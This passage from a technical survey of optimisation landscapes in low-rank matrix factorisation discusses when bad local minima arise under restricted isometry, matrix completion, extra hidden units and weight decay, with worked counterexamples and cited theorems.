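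After a small enough change to the true vector, most of these runs still end near the same minimum as before, but only two of the minima remain global. With M = 2^⌈n/2⌉ minima in total, training fails with probability at least (1 − 2/M)², which is 1 − O(2^(−n/2)). For n = 20 that is 99.6%. The result also covers gradient descent and several related methods, including accelerated gradient descent, if their steps are small enough. Yalcin and colleagues expect stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from part of the data, to fail in the same way, but their proof does not cover it directly.

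The proof does not establish how small the change to the true vector must be. Yalcin and colleagues tested this for n = 20 with random patterns of observed entries, using 300 random starts for each of 100 sizes of change. For small changes, the success rate was below 1/2ˢ⁻¹, where s is again the number of positions in the set with large entries. Training would have this success rate if it were equally likely to reach each of the 2ˢ minima, two of which are global. In most of the problems, training succeeded much more often once the total length of the change exceeded 0.2. Tests with more hidden units gave similar results.

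These failures occur near data that several matrices fit exactly. Yalcin and colleagues suggest measuring how hard a problem is for gradient training by its distance from such data. Their theorem shows that training fails from almost every starting point on some problems, but it does not establish how often such problems arise. Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, prove that the usual loss for equal factors has no bad minima when the observed entries are random and the true matrix is suitably spread out. Real data may not meet these conditions. Terray (2025), in *Variable projection framework for the reduced-rank matrix approximation problem by weighted least-squares*, points out that the assumption of randomly missing entries is often unrealistic, especially in the physical sciences.

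## When the truth is low-rank and the measurements are even

Several well-known theorems rule out bad local minima for networks with a bottleneck and for losses other than plain squared error, under two assumptions. The first is that a matrix of rank at most k fits the data, exactly or up to small noise. The second is that the measurements are even, so that the loss is about equally sensitive to every low-rank error. The theorems can seem to contradict the 2014 claim because it makes neither assumption.

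### Measuring a matrix evenly

Matrix sensing is the problem of recovering an unknown matrix A from weighted sums of its entries. Each measurement has its own table of coefficients, the same size as A, and returns the sum of the products of matching entries. If φ(A) is the list of results, training minimises

‖φ(A − UVᵀ)‖²,

which has the same form as the random quadratic losses of Trager and colleagues. In matrix completion, the data are some of the entries of A. Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, treat this as a special case of sensing in which each table of coefficients has a single nonzero entry.

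The measurements satisfy restricted isometry with constant δ if, after multiplying φ by a suitable constant,

(1 − δ)‖E‖² ≤ ‖φ(E)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖E‖²

for every matrix E of rank at most 2k. The rank is 2k because E stands for the difference between two matrices of rank at most k. If δ is below 1, two different matrices of rank at most k cannot produce the same data, since φ would then be zero on their difference. The ratio (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) limits how much more strongly the loss can register one error than another of the same size. It is 1.5 at δ = 1/5 and 3 at δ = 1/2.

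Bhojanapalli, Neyshabur and Srebro (2016), in *Global Optimality of Local Search for Low Rank Matrix Recovery*, note that if the measurement coefficients are independent and normally distributed, a number of measurements proportional to nk/δ² is enough for restricted isometry on n×n matrices. They also give an example of poor measurements, which involve only the first half of the rows and columns. Adding more of these measurements never gives any information about the bottom-right quarter of the matrix, so restricted isometry fails for every δ below 1.

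It also fails in every completion problem with a missing entry, because the matrix with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere has rank one, but φ maps it to zero. Completion therefore needs a different theorem.

In weighted approximation, the ratio is the largest entry weight divided by the smallest. Srebro and Jaakkola's 2×2 example with double weight on the diagonal has a ratio of 2, so δ = 1/3.

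### Why even measurements leave no bad minima

Bhojanapalli and colleagues model a symmetric matrix A with no negative eigenvalues as UUᵀ. They prove that every local minimum reproduces A exactly if A has rank at most k, the data contain no noise and δ is below 1/5.

Neyshabur and Srebro made the 2014 claim with one co-author. There they cited Srebro and Jaakkola (2003) for the claim that bad local minima are abundant. In the 2016 paper they cite it for the fact that the fully observed problem has none, and they do not mention the earlier sentence. They still write that the sensing problem "could have many bad local minima" in general, so the theorem gives conditions under which these disappear.

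The proof moves from the current factor U towards a factor of the true matrix A. Since A has rank at most k, it equals ZZᵀ for some Z with k columns. For any orthogonal k×k matrix R, ZR is an equally good factor, so we choose the R that brings ZR as close to U as possible. The step from U to ZR is then D = ZR − U. Ge, Jin and Zheng's simplified version of the original argument needs only a single path.

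Let E = A − UUᵀ be the residual at U. After a fraction t of the step, the factor is U + tD, and multiplying out gives the new residual

(1 − t)(E + tDDᵀ).

The loss along the path is therefore

(1 − t)²‖φ(E) + tφ(DDᵀ)‖².

At a critical point, the term proportional to t must vanish. This forces the sum of the products of matching entries of φ(E) and φ(DDᵀ) to equal ‖φ(E)‖², and the coefficient of t² then becomes

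‖φ(DDᵀ)‖² − 3‖φ(E)‖².

If this is negative, the loss curves downwards along the path and the critical point is a strict saddle.

When R aligns the factors as well as possible, ‖DDᵀ‖² is at most 2‖E‖². Restricted isometry then bounds the coefficient of t² by

2(1 + δ)‖E‖² − 3(1 − δ)‖E‖² = −(1 − 5δ)‖E‖²,

which is negative for δ < 1/5 unless E is already zero. The alignment matters because U could be close to −Z. UUᵀ would then be almost correct, but a step towards Z would be long and could pass through much worse matrices.

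For noisy data, Bhojanapalli and colleagues require δ < 1/10. If the noise in each measurement is independent and normal with standard deviation σ, then with high probability every local minimum lies within 20σ√(log n / N) of A, where N is the number of measurements. This region may contain several local minima, some slightly worse than others. Without noise, the same condition on δ gives a lower limit on the downward curvature at every critical point that is not a local minimum. A noisy version of gradient descent therefore reaches A from a random start in polynomially many steps.

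In their experiments, gradient descent succeeded well beyond the conditions the theorem covers. For 100×100 matrices of rank 1 to 20, it began to succeed from a random start at about 2nk measurements, or 2,000 for rank 10. With so few measurements, the loss weights some rank-20 matrices about 30 times as heavily as others, so δ is above 0.9. Starting from a singular value decomposition of the data instead made no noticeable difference.

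### Completion from random entries

The theorem of Ge and colleagues on matrix completion replaces restricted isometry with three other conditions. Each entry of a symmetric d×d matrix ZZᵀ is observed independently with probability p, except that mirror-image entries appear together. The matrix must be incoherent, which means that no row of Z is much longer than the average row:

‖Zᵢ‖ ≤ (μ/√d)‖Z‖

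for some moderate number μ. Without this condition, a matrix could have all its nonzero entries in one small block, and a random sample would probably contain only zeros.

The third condition concerns the loss. Training might reach a factor X with a few very long rows, even if the true factor has none, and the sample would then give a poor picture of the error. Ge and colleagues therefore add a penalty proportional to

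Σ (‖Xᵢ‖ − c)⁴,

where the sum runs over the rows of X that are longer than a threshold c. The threshold is high enough that the penalty is zero at the true factor.

Their proof is easiest to follow with one hidden unit and a true vector z of length one. Suppose first that every entry is available. At a second-order point x, the zero gradient implies (xᵀz)² = ‖x‖⁴. The curvature in the direction of z cannot be negative, which implies ‖x‖² ≥ 1/3, so xᵀz is not zero. The slope in the direction of z is proportional to (xᵀz)(1 − ‖x‖²) and must be zero, so x has length one and must be z or −z.

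Every step of this argument compares sums over the entries of a matrix. With random sampling, each sum is close to p times its full value if a few large entries do not dominate it. The same steps then show that x is close to z or −z, and a separate argument shows that x equals one of them exactly. The proof for plain squared error, which uses singular vectors, is harder to extend to random sampling because the observed part of a matrix has different singular vectors from the whole.

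For k hidden units and a true matrix of rank k, the theorem requires p to be at least a constant times

max(μ⁶κ¹⁶k⁴, μ⁴κ⁴k⁶) · log²d / d,

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of Z. If μ, κ and k stay fixed as the matrix grows, the number of observed entries only has to grow like d log²d, although the matrix has d² entries. The dependence on κ is severe, however. Doubling it can multiply the required number of entries by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The theorem says how the requirement grows with d, but it is of little use for deciding whether a particular table of ratings has enough entries.

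Random sampling also rules out the deliberately chosen patterns of missing entries with which Yalcin and colleagues produced exponentially many bad minima.

### How even the measurements must be

The condition δ < 1/5 is very strict. In *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?*, Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues (2018) put the ratio for measurements in real applications at 100 to 10,000, which corresponds to δ between 0.98 and 0.9998. They asked whether any δ below 1 might be enough and found a counterexample at δ = 1/2.

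Their example has three measurements of a symmetric 2×2 matrix, enough to determine it. Rotating the coordinates by 45° turns it into the weighted example of Li, Zhu and Tang, except that every entry of the target is 1/2 instead of 1. The model is xxᵀ, with weight 3 on the diagonal entries and weight 1 on the off-diagonal entries. This ratio is the threshold above which Li, Zhu and Tang found bad local minima.

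At x = (1/2, −1/2), the fitted matrix has 1/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 elsewhere, and the loss is 1.5. The gradient is zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 8, so x is a second-order point. It is not a local minimum, because the loss falls along a curved path to 1.5 − 6s⁴, where s is the component of x in the direction of the true vector. The drop is only 0.0006 at s = 0.1. If the diagonal weight is even slightly above 3, a bad local minimum replaces this point.

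Zhang and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent on the example 100,000 times from random starts. After 1,000 steps, 12.1% of the runs had failed to find the true matrix. Some of these might have escaped later, since the loss can still decrease from that point. But in a similar problem with a 12×12 matrix, also with δ = 1/2, 59 of 1,000 runs were still far from the true matrix after 10,000 steps.

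A larger δ did not make failure more likely. In another problem with a 12×12 matrix, this time with two hidden units and δ of about 0.97, all 1,000 random starts reached the truth. The problem still had a bad local minimum, and runs that started there stayed stuck. Most of the other problems Zhang and colleagues constructed behaved like this one.

They also prove that bad minima can occur almost anywhere. For any two nonzero vectors x and z that are not multiples of each other, there is a set of measurements with δ < 1 for which zzᵀ is the truth and x is a bad local minimum. For example, if x and z are perpendicular and equally long, their formula guarantees such a set with δ of at most 0.956. To find these sets, they fix x and z and search over φ. The slopes and curvatures at x depend linearly on φᵀφ, so the search for the most even measurements is a convex problem. Each x may need different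 measurements, so the result does not imply that any single problem has many bad minima.

Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei (2019), in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima*, use the same method to find the exact threshold for one hidden unit and a true matrix of rank one. They prove that δ < 1/2 rules out bad second-order points, and that no weaker condition on δ alone would. For larger δ, they give a guarantee that depends on the starting point, for optimisation methods that never increase the loss and that converge to a second-order point. At δ = 0.9, for example, such a method recovers the truth if it starts with less than 1% of the loss at x = 0.

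They also looked for bad second-order points at higher ranks. They drew 10,000 random pairs of candidate and true factors and computed the smallest possible δ for each pair. The lowest values were close to 0.5 for rank one, about 0.8 for rank two and about 0.97 for rank three. This made higher ranks look safer than they are. In *Sharp Global Guarantees for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Recovery in the Overparameterized Regime*, Richard Zhang (2021) proves that the threshold is exactly 1/2 at every rank when k equals the true rank r*, and that it changes when k exceeds r*. Counterexamples exist at higher ranks, but they are too rare for random sampling to find.

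These results use equal factors. McRae and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*, extend the threshold of 1/2 to separate factors U and V and to noisy data. If k = r* and the loss has no penalty, every second-order point satisfies

‖UVᵀ − A‖ ≤ √(2k) · s / (1/2 − δ),

where s measures the noise. To compute s, multiply each measurement's table of coefficients by the noise in that measurement, add the results and take the largest singular value of the sum.

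### A weaker condition than restricted isometry

Restricted isometry fails for many practical measurements because it limits how large ‖φ(E)‖² can be for every low-rank matrix E of norm one. Suppose that each table of coefficients is a product abᵀ of two random vectors, which takes much less memory to store than a full table. With N such measurements of a 1,000×1,000 matrix, ‖φ(E)‖² is about N for a typical E of norm one. But if E is one of the coefficient tables, scaled to norm one, the measurement that uses that table contributes about a million by itself. To keep δ small, N would have to be much larger than a million, which is the number of entries in the matrix.

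McRae (2026), in *Low-rank matrix recovery landscapes beyond RIP with application to rank-one measurements*, shows that such extreme cases need not matter. The theorem has two conditions:

- For every matrix P of rank at most k, ‖φ(P − A)‖² is at least c₁‖P − A‖², so the loss cannot overlook an error.
- For every matrix H of the form LA + AR, ‖φ(H)‖² is at most c₂‖H‖². These matrices are the directions in which A can change without a change in rank.

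If c₂/c₁ is below about 1.42, every second-order point recovers A exactly from noise-free data and approximately from noisy data. This threshold is stricter than the 3 that corresponds to δ = 1/2, but the upper limit now applies to far fewer matrices. For random products abᵀ, a number of measurements proportional to k(m + n) log(m + n) is enough to satisfy both conditions with high probability.

The theorem still does not cover matrix completion. If P differs from A mainly in the missing entries, the loss does not include most of the error, and the first condition fails. As possible remedies, McRae suggests adding a penalty like that of Ge and colleagues or proving that second-order points are incoherent without any penalty.

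### When the true rank exceeds k

All the exact guarantees in these papers assume that A has rank at most k. The theorem for general losses that Chi and colleagues review makes the corresponding assumption that some matrix of rank k minimises the loss over all matrices. The proof by Bhojanapalli and colleagues uses the assumption about A from the first step, where it considers moving towards a factor Z that has k columns and produces A. No such Z exists if A has rank above k.

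The network then cannot recover the truth, as Shi and Ma (2026) point out in *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing*. It could still find the best rank-k approximation, as it does under plain squared error, where δ = 0. But that guarantee no longer holds once δ is even slightly above zero.

When the true rank exceeds k, no positive δ is small enough to rule out bad local minima, as Srebro and Jaakkola's 2×2 example shows. Its bad local minimum appears at a diagonal weight of about 1.07, which corresponds to δ of about 0.03, far below both 1/5 and 1/2. Changing the matrix's entry of 1.1 can bring this threshold as close to zero as desired. If the entry is 1, the two singular values are equal, and any extra weight on the diagonal, however small, produces two equally good minima. Raising the entry very slightly above 1 then keeps both minima but makes one worse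 than the other.

Such a minimum may do little harm. In this family of examples, a smaller δ requires singular values that are closer together, and keeping the wrong one then costs less. The theorems for true ranks above k accordingly limit how far a local minimum can be from A, without showing that it is global. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that if δ is below 1/100 and there is no noise, every local minimum satisfies

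‖UUᵀ − A‖ ≤ 4(‖A − A_k‖ + δ‖A − A_k‖_*),

where A_k is the best approximation of rank k and ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. No matrix of rank k can come closer to A than ‖A − A_k‖, so if δ is very small, a local minimum is at most about four times as far away as the best approximation. The bound is useful only when A is nearly of rank k. For diag(3, 1) and one hidden unit, it allows a distance of at least 4, but even the zero matrix is only 3.16 away.

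For matrix completion, Chen and Li (2017), in *Model-free Nonconvex Matrix Completion*, likewise bound how well local minima approximate a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. They do not assume that the matrix has rank k or is incoherent.

McRae and Zhang's bound also applies if we treat A_k as the truth and the rest of A as noise. Under plain squared error, s is then the largest singular value that the network must omit, and every second-order point lies within 2√(2k) · s of A_k. For Srebro and Jaakkola's matrix, with singular values of 1.5 and 1.4, this distance is about 4. The approximation that keeps the wrong singular piece is only about 2 from the best one, so the bound does not rule it out.

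## Whether adding hidden units removes bad local minima

Shi and Ma note that when the true rank r* is unknown, practitioners normally set k well above their best guess to be safe. Many also expect the extra units to make training easier. They do once k reaches min(m, n), because the network is then filling and a smooth convex loss has no bad local minima. But a filling network has more weights than the full matrix has entries, which defeats the purpose of factorising. Between k = r* and a filling network, the effect of extra units depends on the loss. For some losses, a fixed multiple of r* is enough to remove every bad minimum, while for others a larger network has a bad minimum where a smaller one has none.

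### A threshold based on conditioning

Suppose the second derivative of the loss along any change D in the product always lies between μ‖D‖² and L‖D‖². L measures the loss's smoothness and μ measures its strong convexity. The condition number L/μ is 1 for plain squared error.

Richard Zhang (2022), in *Improved Global Guarantees for the Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization via Rank Overparameterization*, considers symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues and the model UUᵀ. If the best such matrix has rank r*, every second-order point is a global minimum as long as

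k > ¼(L/μ − 1)² r*.

At L/μ = 5, the number of hidden units k must exceed 4r*, where r* is the rank of the true matrix, so a true matrix of rank three needs at least 13 hidden units. If L/μ is below 3, k = r* is enough. L/μ corresponds to (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), so L/μ = 3 matches the restricted isometry threshold of δ = 1/2.

| Hidden units k | L/μ must be below | Equivalent δ |
|---|---|---|
| r* | 3 | 0.50 |
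| 4r* | 5 | 0.67 |
| 9r* | 7 | 0.75 |
| 16r* | 9 | 0.80 |
| 100r* | 21 | 0.91 |

The largest ratio L/μ that the theorem covers grows only with the square root of k. At L/μ = 100, the low end of the range that Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues gave for real applications, the theorem requires more than 2,450 hidden units for each unit of true rank. For the table of 10,000 users and 1,000 films, 1,000 hidden units are already enough to represent any table of that size. If entries are missing, μ is zero and the theorem does not apply. Zhang points out that adding a small multiple of ‖P‖² to the loss, where P is the product of the factors, makes L/μ finite. But with a multiple of 0.01 the ratio is still 101, and the extra term can change the rank of the best solution.

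The threshold is the best possible that depends only on L/μ and r*. Zhang constructs losses with a bad second-order point for every k up to ¼(L/μ − 1)² + r* − 1, which leaves a gap when r* is above one. McRae and Zhang close this gap with examples for every k from r* up to ¼(L/μ − 1)² r*, on matrices with at least k + r* rows and columns. They also extend the guarantee to factorisations with separate factors U and V.

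In a small experiment, Zhang used a 5×5 problem with true rank two and a known bad second-order point at k = 3, and ran accelerated gradient descent 100 times from random points near it. With three hidden units, about 95 runs stayed stuck; with four, all 100 succeeded. The theorem does not cover the four-unit case, because L/μ is about 3.83 and the theorem therefore requires more than four units. The idle-unit argument explains the escapes, since a spare unit turns any existing bad minimum into a saddle. Because every run started near one known bad point, the experiment cannot rule out bad points elsewhere.

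Extra units can also slow training. According to Zhang, the error of gradient descent shrinks by a constant factor per step when k = r* but more slowly when k is larger, although a modified algorithm restores the faster rate. *Escaping Local Minima Provably in Non-convex Matrix Sensing* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result that the slowdown can be exponential.

### Why extra units help

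A bad local minimum must use every hidden unit, and units that fit the wrong thing add to the error, so a bad minimum with more units has more of this error. If the loss is well-conditioned, that error must show up in the loss. A short calculation then gives a threshold on the number of hidden units, above which such a loss has no bad local minima.

Suppose the data contain no noise, so the gradient of the loss is zero at the true matrix A. Let P be the product at a second-order point and G the gradient there. If P has fewer than k nonzero singular values, there is an idle unit and the point is a global minimum. Otherwise, let s be the smallest of P's k nonzero singular values. No singular value of G can exceed Ls, by the argument about barely used units.

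With ⟨F, H⟩ again the sum of the products of matching entries, strong convexity gives

μ‖P − A‖² ≤ ⟨G, P − A⟩.

At a critical point ⟨G, P⟩ = 0, so the right-hand side equals −⟨G, A⟩. This is at most the largest singular value of G times the nuclear norm ‖A‖_*. Therefore

μ‖P − A‖² ≤ Ls‖A‖_*.

Now take the case where P has missed A completely, so that the rows and columns of P are perpendicular to those of A. Then

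‖P − A‖² = ‖P‖² + ‖A‖² ≥ ks² + ‖A‖² ≥ 2√k · s‖A‖ ≥ 2√(k/r*) · s‖A‖_*.

The first inequality holds because P has k singular values of at least s, the second because x² + y² ≥ 2xy, and the third because A has only r* nonzero singular values. Together, the two results imply that such a point can exist only if L/μ ≥ 2√(k/r*), so none exists when k > ¼(L/μ)² r*.

For L/μ = 5, this simple version requires more than 6.25r* units. Zhang's sharper proof lowers this threshold to 4r* by using the upper bound on curvature a second time. If P and A overlap, only the part of A outside the rows and columns of P matters. Zhang handles this case by extending the Eckart–Young theorem with a term that penalises the overlap.

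### Counting constraints instead

An older bound on k does not depend on conditioning. It comes from semidefinite programs, which minimise a linear cost ⟨C, X⟩ over symmetric n×n matrices X that have no negative eigenvalues and satisfy M linear equations. Burer and Monteiro replaced X by YYᵀ, where Y has only k columns. This saves memory but makes the problem non-convex. In 2005 they showed that any bad local minimum must correspond to a special kind of face of the convex set of allowed matrices X, but they did not show how common such faces are.

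Boumal, Voroninski and Bandeira answered this in *The non-convex Burer-Monteiro approach works on smooth semidefinite programs* (2016). If

k(k + 1)/2 > M,

then for almost every cost matrix C, every second-order point is a global minimum. The theorem assumes that the set of allowed X is bounded and that the allowed Y form a smooth surface. In the standard relaxation of the maximum-cut problem, for example, each of the n diagonal entries of X must equal 1, so M = n. For n = 1,000, 45 columns are enough, because 45 × 46/2 = 1,035.

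The theorem combines a count of dimensions with the idle-unit argument. At a critical point there is a multiplier λᵢ for each constraint matrix Aᵢ, such that

(C − λ₁A₁ − … − λ_M A_M)Y = 0.

If Y has rank k, the matrix in brackets sends k independent directions to zero. Symmetric matrices with this property form a set whose dimension is k(k + 1)/2 lower than that of all symmetric matrices. The M multipliers can add back at most M dimensions. So if k(k + 1)/2 is larger than M, then for almost every cost matrix C, all critical points have rank below k. The k columns of Y are then linearly dependent, and any second-order critical point with linearly dependent columns is a global minimum.

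"Almost every" leaves out some cost matrices, but Boumal, Voroninski and Bandeira (2018) prove in *Deterministic guarantees for Burer-Monteiro factorizations of smooth semidefinite programs* that a large enough k works for every cost matrix C. In practice, an algorithm stops at a point that is only approximately critical and only approximately satisfies the constraints. To handle this, Cifuentes and Moitra (2019) slightly perturb the cost and the constraints in *Polynomial time guarantees for the Burer-Monteiro method*, and show that the method then reaches any desired accuracy in polynomial time if k is a little above √(2M).

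There is almost no room to lower the bound in general. Waldspurger and Waters show in *Rank optimality for the Burer-Monteiro factorization* (2018) that bad second-order points can exist when

k(k + 1)/2 + kr* ≤ M.

With 1,000 constraints and a rank-one solution, this allows bad points for k up to 43. The guarantee starts at k = 45, so only k = 44 is undecided.

A similar count applies to squared error with N measurements. McRae and Zhang describe a 2018 theorem by Bhojanapalli, Boumal and colleagues that requires k to be above about √(2N). If the film service had 100,000 ratings, 1% of the table, about 447 hidden units would be enough, compared with 1,000 for a filling network. But the guarantee holds only with a random linear term added to the loss, and people rarely add one. Without that term, bad second-order points can remain even when k is above the threshold.

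The constraint count and the conditioning threshold use different information. The count depends on how many independent gradients the loss can have, which M constraints or N measurements limit. The gradients of a strongly convex loss fill the whole space of symmetric matrices, which has dimension n(n + 1)/2, so for such a loss the count gives a guarantee only for filling networks. The conditioning threshold can be much lower because it excludes very uneven losses. Zhang's counterexample for r* = 1 and k = n − 1 has a condition number of 1 + 2√(n − 1), or 21 for n = 101. Bad minima in nearly filling networks therefore require a condition number that grows with the size of the matrix. The count still works when μ is zero, where the conditioning threshold gives no guarantee.

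### When a larger network is worse

Zhang's theorem uses the condition number over all matrices, although the proof only needs the curvature along changes of rank up to k + r*, the highest rank that P − A can have. McRae and Zhang's theorem makes this weaker assumption. For squared error with linear measurements and no noise, every second-order point recovers A if restricted isometry holds at rank k + r* with

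δ < 1/(1 + √(r*/k)).

As k grows, the limit on δ rises, but δ can rise too, because the condition covers matrices of higher rank. Extra units help if δ stays the same at higher ranks, but they can do harm if it rises too fast. McRae and Zhang prove that both the limit on δ and the rank k + r* are sharp.

They give a family of examples in which k = r* is safe and a larger k is not. The smallest version uses 3×3 matrices. Let the true matrix be A = diag(1, 0, 0), write E = P − A for the error, and let the loss be

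Σ Eᵢⱼ² − 0.4(E₁₁ − (E₂₂ + E₃₃)/√2)².

The loss is zero only at P = A. Its second term reduces the loss for one pattern of error, in which the first diagonal entry is too small and the other two are too large. For an error of norm one, the reduction is at most 0.8, so in general the loss weights some errors up to five times as heavily as others. An error of rank two cannot match the whole pattern, so the reduction is at most 0.6 and the maximum ratio falls to 1/0.4 = 2.5.

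| Hidden units k | Largest ratio at rank k + r* | Theorem needs a ratio below | Bad minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | none |
| 2 | 5 | 3.83 | at least one |
| 3 | 5 | 4.46 | none, because the network is filling |

With two units, the bad minimum is at the product P = diag(0, √2/3, √2/3), where the loss is 1/3. The slope of the loss with respect to each entry of P is zero there, except for entry (1, 1), where it is −2/3. Increasing this entry alone would therefore reduce the loss. But both units are already used for the other two diagonal entries, and redirecting one of them also creates errors elsewhere in the first row and column. Changing that unit's outgoing and incoming weights by ε in the first coordinate adds ε² to entry (1, 1), which reduces the loss by 0.67ε². The errors add 0.94ε², so the loss rises.

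With one unit, the corresponding critical point is about diag(0, 0.35, 0), with a loss of 1/2. The slope for entry (1, 1) is −1, because the error matches less of the discounted pattern. The same change reduces the loss by ε², while its side effects add only 0.71ε², so this point is a saddle. With a third unit, the network can increase entry (1, 1) without changing the other two units, so the bad minimum at k = 2 becomes a saddle.

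This is consistent with the idle-unit argument, which does not rule out new bad minima that use every unit. The two-unit network can represent everything the one-unit network can, and its best loss is just as good. However, training it to a second-order point can fail to find A, which the one-unit network always finds when trained to such a point. McRae and Zhang report that local optimisation from random starts occasionally ends at the bad minima in their examples.

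Adding hidden units can create a bad local minimum even when the measurements are nearly perfect at low rank. For a true matrix of rank one, McRae and Zhang's construction includes measurements with a ratio of only 1.11 on matrices of rank two, which corresponds to δ of about 0.05. This δ is comfortably small enough to rule out bad local minima with one hidden unit, but one exists with 19 hidden units.

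The examples undermine what was the usual advice, to add hidden units when δ at rank 2r* is at least 0.5 but below 1/√2, or about 0.71. In this range, the factorised problem with k = r* can have bad minima, while convex methods that minimise over the full matrix with a nuclear norm penalty still recover A. Adding hidden units works if δ does not rise much with rank. For example, 6r* hidden units are enough if δ is still at most 0.71 at rank 7r*, so checking δ at rank 2r* alone does not show whether adding units will work.

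With a nuclear norm penalty, the sharp condition for a global minimum to recover A depends on r* but not on k, as long as k is at least r*, according to *Sharp Restricted Isometry Thresholds for Global Minima of Rank-Restricted Matrix LASSO* (2026). Any harm from extra hidden units therefore comes from making a global minimum harder to find.

Adding hidden units can also increase the error when the data are noisy and the loss has no penalty. McRae and Zhang's upper bound on the error of a second-order point contains the factor √(k + r*), and a simple example shows that some growth with k is unavoidable. Suppose every entry is observed and the true matrix has r* singular values, all equal to 1. The noise cancels this matrix and adds another with k singular values of 1, in perpendicular directions, so the data equal the second matrix. A network with k units fits the data exactly and is therefore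 at a distance of √(k + r*) from the true matrix. For r* = 2, this distance is 2 with two units and 10 with 98 units.

### An experiment with random measurements

McRae and Zhang designed their examples to fail, so they also tested ordinary random measurements. The true matrix was 50×51 with two singular values of 1. They took 475 noiseless measurements, each using a table of independent, normally distributed coefficients. They trained networks with different values of k from random starts, using a second-order method, and averaged the error over 50 draws of the measurements.

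With k = 2, the true rank, training recovered the matrix. With slightly more units, bad local minima appeared and the average error rose. With more units still, the bad minima disappeared. The 3×3 example followed the same pattern, but here the problem became benign before k was large enough for a filling network.

Random measurements can behave like the designed examples because a fixed number of them constrains higher-rank matrices less tightly. The 50×51 matrices of rank two form a set of dimension 198, far below the 475 measurements. The dimension is 388 for rank four and 480 for rank five, which exceeds the number of measurements. With five or more units, we can therefore expect many different matrices to fit the data exactly. McRae and Zhang added a tiny penalty on the weights so that there would be only one global minimum.

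Neither kind of theorem explains the full pattern. With so few measurements, δ is probably well above 1/2 even at k = 2, so the restricted isometry theorem does not explain the success there. The constraint-counting theorem requires at least 31 units and a random change to the loss. The experiment covers one matrix size and one true rank, and McRae and Zhang leave the cause to future work. Still, the experiment shows that adding a few units as a safety margin can make the outcome worse, even on measurements that nobody chose to be difficult.

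### Problems where extra units provably help

Synchronisation means recovering n hidden orthogonal d×d matrices from noisy products of pairs of them. The simplest case, d = 1, is like dividing n people into two groups using unreliable reports of whether each pair belongs together, with each person's group represented by a hidden sign, 1 or −1. The factorised version replaces each sign with a unit vector with k entries and scores the vectors by how well they agree with the reports. The vectors can rotate when k = 2, whereas for k = 1 they are just signs and cannot change gradually.

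Ling (2026), in *Improved Global Landscape Guarantees for Low-rank Factorization in Synchronization*, studies when this problem has no bad local minima. The result depends on a matrix that describes the curvature at the global solution. For d = 1, its smallest eigenvalue is zero, and the ratio that matters is the largest eigenvalue divided by the second smallest. More noise usually makes this ratio larger. There are no bad second-order points if

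λ_max/λ₂ < k,

a condition that Rakoto Endor and Waldspurger had already proved to be the best possible for d = 1. With 1,000 people and a ratio of 3.5, four hidden units are enough, compared with the 45 that the constraint count requires.

Ling's main improvement is for larger d. For 3×3 orthogonal matrices, which describe rotations and reflections in space, a simplified form of the new bound allows a ratio of up to 2.08 with 10 units and 4.53 with 20, compared with 1.83 and 3.5 under the earlier bound. More hidden units thus guarantee success at higher noise levels.

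Adding hidden units cannot invalidate this guarantee, because the eigenvalue ratio depends only on the data and the global solution. In matrix sensing, by contrast, each extra unit requires the restricted isometry condition to hold for matrices of higher rank, whose norms the measurements may preserve less evenly.

Extra hidden units also seem to help in phase retrieval, which recovers a signal x with n entries from the squared magnitudes of its inner products with known vectors. This problem arises in imaging methods that record the intensity of light but not its phase. Each measurement is linear in the rank-one matrix xx*, where * denotes the conjugate transpose, so r* = 1. If the measurement vectors are random and normally distributed, one hidden unit is enough to avoid bad local minima with about n log n measurements. With only a constant multiple of n measurements, one unit seems to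 be too few, but McRae has shown that a number of units proportional to log n leaves no bad minima.

*Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves a comparable result for a more realistic kind of measurement, in which random masks modify the signal and a detector records the intensities of its Fourier transform. When there is no noise and the number of masks is proportional to log n, a number of hidden units proportional to log⁵(2n) is enough to make every critical point either a global minimum or a strict saddle. The proof uses a lower bound on the loss that holds for every matrix without negative eigenvalues, whatever its rank, so adding hidden units does not weaken the bound.

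The number of units in this theorem is too large to be useful for practical sizes. With natural logarithms and a proportionality constant of one, log⁵(2n) is about 25,000 for n = 1,000, even though 1,000 units would already make the network filling. This number falls below n only when the signal has more than about 500,000 entries.

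## Limiting the size of the weights instead of the number of hidden units

For a smooth convex loss, a penalty on the size of the weights together with enough hidden units rules out bad local minima, as Neyshabur and colleagues wrote in 2014. But enough hidden units would rule them out even without the penalty. If a narrow hidden layer still limits the rank, bad local minima can remain despite the penalty.

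The usual penalty is weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Training then minimises

ℓ(UVᵀ) + (λ/2)(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²),

where the positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The name comes from gradient descent, where the penalty makes every weight shrink by the same proportion at each step.

### Weight decay as a convex penalty on the product

Many pairs of factors give the same product P, and the penalty favours the smallest pair. If k is at least the rank of P, the cost of that pair is the nuclear norm of P:

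‖P‖_* = min ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) over all U and V with UVᵀ = P.

To prove this, write P as the sum of its singular pieces σᵢpᵢqᵢᵀ and let Q be the sum of the matrices pᵢqᵢᵀ. Then ⟨Q, P⟩ is the sum of the singular values, ‖P‖_*. For any factors with UVᵀ = P,

⟨Q, UVᵀ⟩ = ⟨U, QV⟩ ≤ ‖U‖‖QV‖ ≤ ‖U‖‖V‖ ≤ ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²).

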